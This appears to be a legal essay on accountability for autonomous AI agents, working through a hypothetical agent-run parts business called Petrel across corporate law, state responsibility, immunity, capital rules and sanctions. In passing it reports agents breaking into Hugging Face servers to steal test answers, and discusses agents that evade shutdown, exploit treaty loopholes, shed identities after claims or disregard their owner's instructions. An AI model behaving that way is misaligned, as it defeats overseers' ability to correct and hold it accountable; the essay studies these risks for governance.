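Suppose Argentina has passed the May draft unchanged. The engineer registers Petrel SAS Automatizada in Buenos Aires, with herself as the only shareholder and a local accountant as its representative. She moves the payment account into the company's name and has Petrel transfer the cryptocurrency to a new company wallet. A repair shop in Salt Lake City then buys four hundred presser feet, which turn out to be badly machined and damage its customers' machines.

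The shop sues in Utah, but its claim is against an Argentine company, so the state's law against recognising AI personhood should not matter. American courts ordinarily accept that a foreign company exists if the law of the place that formed it says so, much as the House of Lords accepted the Arab Monetary Fund. The company could not avoid the claim by pointing out that software ran it, and the engineer would not want that argument to succeed, because she would then lose her limited liability.

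The company could also sue if the shop had not paid. The federal rules of procedure make a company's capacity to sue depend on the law under which it was organised. A dispute over presser feet would be too small for a federal court to hear, but a state court would probably reach the same answer, though it might first ask whether the company did enough business in Utah to need registration there.

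The answers change if Argentina follows Vítolo and makes Petrel itself a person. Under the federal rules, whether a party that is neither an individual nor a corporation can sue generally depends on the law of the state where the court sits, and Utah's courts may not recognise personhood in AI. If they don't, Petrel could not sue the shop for an unpaid bill. The engineer might try to sue instead, but under Argentine law the shop would owe the money to Petrel, not to her.

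The ban would not help the shop if its parts were faulty. It would remove the defendant that Argentina had created, so the shop, like the one in Toronto, would have to pursue the engineer, who could answer that the seller was Petrel. Legislators who pass such bans mostly worry about owners who hide behind machines, but when a foreign state has granted personality, a ban could leave their own residents with nobody to sue. A better rule would let residents sue the agent without giving it any rights in return. Courts already do something similar when they hold a body to obligations it undertook while claiming to be a company.

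If Ohio enacted its bill, a shop in Cleveland would raise a different problem, because the Argentine company would exist but have a kind of manager that Ohio forbids. American courts usually apply the law of the place where a company was formed to its internal arrangements. An Ohio judge could refuse to do so on grounds of public policy, but that would again be most likely to hurt the local buyer, whose contract might not bind anyone.

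The more serious threat to the Argentine company is in Lisbon. English and American courts look at where a company was registered, but courts in some European countries look at where it is actually managed, which is known as the real seat test. Under Portuguese law, a company is governed by the law of the country where its main and effective administration is located. In 2008 Germany's highest civil court applied the same idea to a Swiss company run from Germany and treated it as a German partnership, whose members had no limited liability. If a Portuguese court decided that the engineer was running Petrel's company from her flat, it might apply Portuguese law, under which she had never formed a company.

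She could truthfully answer that she runs nothing. The real seat would then have to be wherever Petrel makes its decisions, which is a data centre in Ireland one week and in Singapore the next. The real seat test assumes that managers work in a particular place. A court could fall back on the place of registration, or on the home of the person who could give instructions if she chose to. Using her home would bring the case back to Lisbon and make the engineer a sole trader again.

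Incorporating inside the European Union would avoid the difficulty. In *Überseering* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany had to let a Dutch company sue even though the company's management had apparently moved to Germany, because companies have a right to establish themselves across the Union. If one member state allowed AI-run companies, the other 26 would find it difficult to deny that they existed. Those states could still regulate what the companies did on their territory, but the first government to act would largely decide for all of them whether to have such companies.

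## Accountability: who answers for an entity without territory

An organisation or company acts only through people and sometimes software, so the law needs rules for deciding which acts count as its own, which lawyers call rules of attribution. A claimant also needs a defendant with money and a court that will hear the case. With a landless entity, any of these can be missing, and there may be no port or central bank to pursue instead.

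### Acts of a state

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out when a state must answer for a wrong. The conduct has to be attributable to the state, and it has to breach one of the state's international obligations. These articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as a record of customary law. An act is the state's own if:

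- an organ of the state did it, meaning any person or body with that status under the state's own law, such as a soldier, a judge or a tax office;
- a body outside the government did it while using governmental powers that the law had given it, as a private prison company does;
- someone did it on the state's instructions or under its direction or control;
- the state later adopted it, as Iran did in 1979 when its leaders endorsed the students who had seized the American embassy.

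A state also answers for organs that disobey it. If a border guard shoots a fisherman against orders, his government is still responsible. This rule does not extend to people who merely work under a state's control, and courts define control narrowly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not treat the rebels' killings as American acts because there was no proof that the United States had controlled the operations in which they took place.

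Petrel is not on this list, and Portugal does not answer for it just because the engineer lives in Lisbon. Governments must still take reasonable care that nobody uses their territory to harm other states. In 1949 the Court held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships. It found that Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. By analogy, a government that knew a dangerous agent was running in a data centre on its soil would have to act. But Petrel changes servers so often that the duty might pass to another government before the first had noticed anything.

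### Agents that a government deploys

If a government deploys the agent, there is at least a state to hold responsible. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build their agents to carry out instructions except where doing so would breach a chosen treaty. Two rival states could then agree to limit cyberattacks, for example, with less need for intrusive inspections because each could rely partly on how the other's agents work. The agents would treat the treaty's text as a limit on their behaviour without having duties under it, much as some AI companies already train models to follow a written constitution.

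Such an agent might still break the treaty. If it were not a legal person and its conduct were not attributable to the state that deployed it, then in law nobody would have broken the treaty. A capable agent could even exploit this, by reasoning that the treaty binds states and that it is neither a state nor part of one. The proposal compares four ways to close the gap:

1. States could negotiate a special liability treaty, as they did for space objects. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. Under the space treaty Canada did not have to prove carelessness, and nobody had to ask what kind of entity a satellite was. A similar treaty for AI would probably take years.
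2. They could make the agent an international person. This would be counterproductive, because it would put a separate person between the state and the act.
3. A state could make the agent a person under its own law and appoint it a state organ.
4. Courts and governments could attribute the agent's conduct to the state without making it a person at all.

*Treaty-Following AI* favours the fourth solution and gives three arguments for it, some stronger than others. One is that an agent may depend on the state so completely that it counts as a de facto state organ. This would be very useful, because the state would then be responsible for a disobedient agent as it is for a disobedient border guard. But the argument fits poorly if the government rents the model and the computing from private companies, as the engineer does.

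A state might also be responsible because it controls the agent, which it instructs and can switch off. But the Nicaragua test requires control of the particular operation, and a government that could have stopped an agent it was not watching did not direct what the agent did. The remaining ground is adoption. The parties could agree in the treaty that each answers for every agent it deploys. It is unclear whether a state can adopt conduct in advance under the 2001 articles, but a treaty clause can create the same duty directly. Such a clause seems the best of the three options, because it does not depend on a theory of what an agent is.

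One sentence in the Commission's commentary on the 2001 articles is difficult to apply to AI agents, because it requires an act of the state to involve some act or omission by a human being or group. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that some human involvement is enough, and that a person has usually configured or deployed the agent. This argument is reasonable, but no international court has tested it.

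The framework barely addresses agents like Petrel, though it mentions that a treaty could make each government responsible for all agents operating from its territory. Ireland would then be responsible for Petrel in the weeks when Petrel operated from there. This would give the Irish government a strong reason to regulate data centres but very little ability to supervise Petrel's sale of bobbin cases.

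### Acts of an organisation, and when its members must answer

The International Law Commission finished a parallel text for international organisations in 2011. The UN General Assembly's *Responsibility of international organizations* (2012) reproduces these articles, which the Assembly noted without deciding whether to turn them into a treaty. They have less authority than the rules for states. The *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011) acknowledges that the Commission had little practice to go on.

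An organisation is responsible for what its organs and agents do in an official capacity and within the organisation's overall functions, even if they exceed their authority. "Agent" here means any person or entity through whom the organisation acts, which seems wide enough to include software. If the squid monitor wrongly reported that a fleet had broken its quota, the joint commission that ran the monitor would be responsible, even if the monitor had failed to follow the commission's instruction to check its data twice.

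Membership alone does not make a state answer for what the organisation does. A member is responsible only if it does something more:

- it knowingly helps the organisation commit the wrong, or directs or coerces it;
- it uses the organisation to get round one of its own obligations;
- it has accepted responsibility towards the injured party;
- it has led the injured party to rely on it.

In the last two cases, the articles presume that the claimant must seek reparation from the organisation first. Members must also fund the organisation's reparations, but only as far as its own rules require.

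The Commission illustrates reliance with an arbitration involving the British company Westland Helicopters, which had contracted with an arms organisation set up by four Arab states. In 1991 the arbitrators found that outsiders had trusted the organisation to meet its commitments "because of the constant support of the member States". The same reasoning might apply to a company that advertises an AI agent under its own name, answers customers' complaints about it and then denies responsibility after an accident.

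### The collapse of the International Tin Council

The International Tin Council was an organisation of more than twenty states and the European Economic Community, based in London. To keep the price of tin stable, its buffer stock manager bought the metal when the price was low and sold it when the price was high. By 1985 demand was weak and producers in non-member countries were selling cheaply. The manager borrowed heavily and promised to buy far more tin than the Council could pay for. On 24 October he told the London Metal Exchange that the Council could not meet its commitments. The exchange stopped trading in tin, and the Council owed banks and metal brokers several hundred million pounds.

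The creditors tried to have the Council wound up like an insolvent company. An English judge refused, because Parliament had not intended that procedure for an organisation that states had set up by treaty. The creditors also sued the member governments, but the House of Lords unanimously rejected their claims on 26 October 1989.

The judges' reasoning resembled that in *Salomon*. A British order of 1972 had given the Council the legal capacities of a company, so its contracts were its own and not its members'. The treaty that established the Council, like the Arab Monetary Fund's, had no effect in English law, so the creditors could not rely on it. They also argued that international law makes members liable for an organisation's debts unless the treaty says otherwise. Lord Templeman found "no plausible evidence" of such a rule, in a passage that the International Law Commission later quoted.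 Lord Justice Nourse, dissenting in the Court of Appeal, had thought that the members should pay whatever the Council could not.

In 1990 the governments settled for £182.5 million, far less than the debt. They had won in court, so they probably paid to end the remaining lawsuits and protect London's reputation as a market. Creditors of an AI agent could not count on a similar settlement, because the agent's owner may have no reputation to protect.

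The ruling is hard on lenders who relied on the governments behind the borrower. Still, banks and brokers could have asked for a guarantee before lending. People an organisation injures by accident have no such chance, so the case for making its members or owners pay is stronger for accidents than for loans.

### Immunity

Even a claimant who has identified the right defendant may find no court willing to hear the case. Courts generally refuse to judge a foreign state for acts it did in a public capacity. International organisations get immunity by treaty or statute, mainly so that the host country cannot put pressure on them through its courts.

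In 2011 a group of people who said that Catholic priests had abused them as children sued the Holy See, Belgian bishops and heads of religious orders in Ghent. They alleged that the Church had covered up the abuse for decades. The Belgian courts gave the Holy See the immunity of a foreign state. In *J.C. and Others v Belgium*, decided on 12 October 2021, the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to one that this did not violate the claimants' right of access to a court.

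Much of the case depended on whether the bishops' conduct could be attributed to the Holy See. Immunity has an exception for some injuries that happen in the country where the court sits. The Belgian judges held that the exception did not apply, because a bishop does not act for the Pope as an employee acts for an employer, and because the Vatican's own alleged failings had taken place in Rome. The claims against the bishops failed separately because they lacked detail. Most of the claimants had received money through an arbitration scheme for abuse in the Church, but no court examined the Holy See's role.

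An agent that worked through many partly independent copies could likewise argue that each copy made its own decisions and that the agent's general policy was set on servers abroad.

Under Italy's 1974 ruling, the Order of Malta has immunity only for acts that serve its public purposes, so buying office furniture would not be protected. Hospitals are harder to classify, because treating patients is the Order's mission but also a service that private clinics sell. Petrel would get no immunity under this test, even if a dozen governments exchanged ambassadors with it, because selling presser feet is ordinary trade.

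International organisations often offer claimants an internal procedure in place of a court. In *Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (1999), two contract workers claimed to be employees of the European Space Agency. The Strasbourg court accepted the agency's immunity, partly because the agency had its own appeals board, but warned that states could not escape their human rights duties by giving powers and immunity to an organisation.

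That safeguard is weaker than it sounds. In 2013 the same court upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of men murdered at Srebrenica in 1995, although the relatives had no other way to bring a claim against the UN. They had partial success suing a member state. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands liable for 10 per cent of the losses connected with about 350 men whom Dutch peacekeepers had sent out of their compound.

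Immunity protects the independence of states and of organisations that serve many states. A commercial agent doesn't need that protection, so a legislature that made one a legal person should not grant it immunity. The squid monitor does need it, but the treaty that gave it immunity could also set up a claims panel for fishing companies, funded in advance.

### Officeholders whom a court can find

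Shruti Rajagopalan, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argues in a 2026 paper, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, that the real gap with AI agents is the lack of a responsible human. For two thousand years, she writes, every non-human legal person has acted through human officeholders whom the law could "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". Her examples include the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body such as a town or guild), the modern company, the Hindu idol, the Islamic endowment or *waqf*, and the river.

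Her examples hold up well. A *waqf* has a manager whom a judge can remove. In 1925 the Privy Council heard a family dispute over where a Hindu idol should be kept, and wanted a disinterested person to speak for the idol in court. New Zealand's Whanganui River has a two-person office that acts in its name. The landless entities fit too. The Pope could find the Grand Master of the Order of Malta and make him resign, and Poland's ministers in exile had addresses in London.

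Rajagopalan sorts AI agents by who builds and runs them. Sometimes one firm does both. OpenAI built and was running the agents that broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 to steal the answers to a test. Sometimes the developer and the deployer are different but known, as with Petrel. In other cases nobody can identify either of them. She applies agency law, products liability, enterprise liability (making a business answer for the risks it creates), negligence and strict liability to these situations. All five fail for an agent with no identifiable developer or deployer, because nobody can be held liable. She thinks making the agent a legal person would not help, since a court would have a name for the defendant but no representative, no assets and no way to make the agent stop.

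She would instead borrow from the rules for ships, aircraft, drones and lorries. Agents would need registration, identification when they act, verification, financial backing, a traceable history and a means of suspension. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also prefer not to treat AI systems as legal persons. They argue that attributing an agent's acts to the humans behind it serves the practical purposes that personhood is meant to serve.

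The historical argument is weaker than it seems, because until recently only human beings could act for a legal person. Software could perform two of the officeholder's four functions reasonably well. A register could make an agent as easy to find as a director, and an agent is easier to replace. The other two functions, answering questions and facing prosecution, still need a human being. A model's written reasoning does not reliably show why it acted, as *Treaty-Following AI* notes in discussing agents that interpret treaties, and prosecution makes sense only for someone who can be punished.

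The Tin Council shows that having officeholders is not enough either. It had an office in London, a manager anyone could find and officials who could be questioned. Its creditors still lost most of a years-long court battle, because the Council had no money and its members did not have to provide any. Financial backing may be the most important of Rajagopalan's six requirements.

### A fire in Toronto

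Suppose Petrel sells a repair shop in Toronto a batch of electric foot pedals for old sewing machines. One overheats at night and burns the building down. The loss is 2 million dollars, the Turkish workshop that made the pedals has closed, and the repair shop has no insurance. Assume a court holds the seller liable for the full loss. Petrel's business has 300,000 dollars, with 100,000 in the payment account and 200,000 in the wallet. The engineer has another 400,000 in savings and property that creditors could reach.

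If Petrel is a tool, as on Chesterman's account of software as an extension of its user, the engineer is the seller and owes the full 2 million dollars. The shop can take the payment account and her own 400,000, which ruins her. She does not have the keys to the wallet, so she would have to tell Petrel to transfer the money. The shop gets 700,000 if Petrel makes the transfer, and 500,000 if it has crashed or disregards her instruction.

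**Petrel's business is a limited company.** The company owes the shop 2 million dollars and has 300,000. The engineer loses the company but keeps her home. The shop gets 15 cents for each dollar it lost, unless it can show that the engineer was personally at fault or used the company to cheat people. If the company also owed a supplier 100,000, the two creditors would share the 300,000 in proportion to their claims, and the shop would get about 286,000.

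**The business has a fully liable promoter.** The promoter guarantees all the business's debts for as long as it exists. The business pays 300,000 and the promoter owes the remaining 1.7 million. If the promoter is the engineer, the shop ends up with 700,000, the same as when Petrel was a tool. If the promoter is a trading firm with 5 million dollars, the shop recovers everything. The shop's recovery therefore depends on the promoter's assets. Argentina's draft would not help the shop, since it ends the promoter's unlimited liability once the company is registered.

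**The business belongs to an organisation with members.** Suppose five governments have set up an organisation by treaty to supply parts to sewing schools, and Petrel trades for it. Ordinary contract and accident law governs the faulty pedal, not international law, so the Tin Council ruling is a better guide than the 2011 articles. The organisation pays 300,000 and its members owe nothing. If they had jointly guaranteed its debts to customers, they would owe the other 1.7 million, or 340,000 each. If the organisation had immunity and refused to waive it, the shop could not enforce any claim.

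| Form | Who owes the money | The shop receives | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The engineer | $700,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Limited company | The company | $300,000 | $1,700,000 |
| Fully liable promoter: the engineer | The entity, then the engineer | $700,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Fully liable promoter: a firm with $5 million | The entity, then the firm | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Organisation, members not liable | The organisation | $300,000 | $1,700,000 |
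| Organisation, members guarantee its debts | The organisation, then its members | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Organisation with immunity | Nobody whom the shop can sue | $0 | $2,000,000 |

The figures, which exclude legal costs, show that Petrel's legal status matters less to the shop than whether someone solvent has promised to pay.

### Capital that an agent must hold

In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (August 2026), Cowen and Pearson consider a case that ordinary liability law cannot handle. They call an agent untethered if there is no practical way to trace its actions to an accountable person or institution. Its creator may have died, released it on purpose or hidden behind a shell company. As a thought experiment, not a recommendation, they ask whether requiring such an agent to hold money would make it behave better.

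Their starting point is what the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem, which is that liability deters people only up to the value of what they can lose. The Toronto fire shows how it works. Suppose the chance of such a fire is one in 500 each year, and an inspection costing 2,000 dollars a year would prevent it. The expected harm is 2,000,000 ÷ 500, or 4,000 dollars a year, so the inspection is worth its price. But a company with 300,000 dollars can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only 600 dollars a year. If it cares only about money, it will skip the inspection. In general, such a company takes a precaution only if

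cost of the precaution < chance of harm × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets.

The inspection becomes worth its cost at assets of 1 million dollars. A capital rule could therefore prevent this fire without requiring the full 2 million, but it would not fully compensate the shop if a fire happened anyway.

Insurance would be cheaper than leaving another 1.7 million dollars idle, probably by a wide margin. The expected loss above Petrel's own 300,000 dollars is 3,400 dollars a year, though an insurer would charge more than that. Cowen and Pearson compare this to car insurance, which motorists buy because few of them could pay for a five-car pile-up. But they also note that premiums encourage care only if they depend on the insured party's record, and an agent may be able to drop its identity after a claim and return under a new one.

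They argue that capital can change an agent's behaviour only if the agent persists over time, values money, and has money that a court can reach. They expect most agents to value money, since an agent needs at least enough to pay for its own computing. They are less sure about persistence, since software can outlast the legal entity that a court punishes, as the Irish Petrel might outlast an A-corp. They call this the incidence problem. Entry also involves a paradox, because an agent that must deposit capital to register must have earned or borrowed it before registering.

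Some of their doubts are about the agents' character. An agent that treats a fine as a price may decide that the harm is worth paying for. A rule that rewards holding money could also give the most power to the agents that want it most. They conclude that capital might restrain agents that mostly behave well anyway but would do little about malicious ones.

Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, points out that nobody can impose a rule on an agent that no one controls, so the rule would bind the companies the agent deals with. Cloud providers and payment firms would be liable for serving an unregistered agent, so agents would need capital to take part in the legal economy. He thinks some evasion is tolerable, since banks' identity checks also miss some criminals and nobody proposes abolishing them.

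Other proposals leave the money with people. Brensing's *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) suggests that an AI system run an operating company under a holding company that humans control, and describes the holding company as the source of ultimate human liability. But because a parent and its subsidiary are separate legal persons, the Toronto shop would still get only 300,000 dollars unless the holding company had signed a guarantee. An AI Frontiers article based on an August 2026 workshop proposes restricting agents' access to the financial system, to stop rogue ones from amassing large sums. That is in tension with any plan that requires agents to hold capital. A deposit that only a court can release would satisfy both, because the agent could lose the money but not spend it.

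### Sanctions against an agent with copies

A state that breaks international law must stop, repair the damage and, where circumstances require, guarantee that it will not do so again. If it refuses, injured states can suspend some of their own obligations towards it, but they cannot abolish it. Domestic authorities have stronger powers over a registered AI agent, but each of these powers achieves less because the agent can be copied.

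Seizure works on things that exist only once. A court can order a bank to hand over the payment account, and it can reach the wallet if the funds pass through an exchange or are in a currency whose issuer can freeze them. Taking Petrel's files achieves little when there is a backup somewhere else. Rajagopalan recommends a comparison with maritime law, which lets a creditor have a ship arrested and sold even if the owner is bankrupt or unknown. But arrest works because a ship is valuable and can be in only one place at a time.

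Suspending an agent requires the companies that supply it to cooperate. The cloud provider could stop Petrel, and the AI company could block its account. The AI company could hardly withdraw the model, because thousands of other customers use it and have done nothing wrong. Neither measure would stop a copy of Petrel running an openly available model on someone's own computer, though that copy would still lose its payment account and probably most of its customers.

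Deregistration would end the legal person, but the software could keep running. Rhodesia survived for fourteen years without recognition, though it had farms, an army and a friendly neighbour. Rajagopalan would treat an agent that cannot show a registration like a ship without a flag, and law-abiding providers may turn it away. This would hurt Petrel badly, because its customers pay through banks and card companies.

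Cowen and Pearson worry that shutting agents down could make matters worse. If a few agents can detect or evade each shutdown, only those will be left to make copies, much as an incomplete course of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria. An agent that expects to be deleted whatever it does also has no reason to obey anyone. Cowen and Pearson therefore prefer fines, which let an agent keep operating legally. Javier Milei has argued that the threat of bankruptcy would itself restrain AI-run companies, but that assumes the agent would see the company's end as its own.

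Preventing a repeat may be the one thing that is easier with software than with people. A company that has injured someone through carelessness can retrain its staff, but it can't be sure the training will work. If the Toronto fire happened because Petrel ignored a supplier's temperature warnings, the engineer could correct the fault in every copy and have somebody test the result. But she would need a complete list of the copies, and Petrel might be the only one that had it. A register could require the responsible person to keep that list and to prove periodically that each copy on it will stop when told to.
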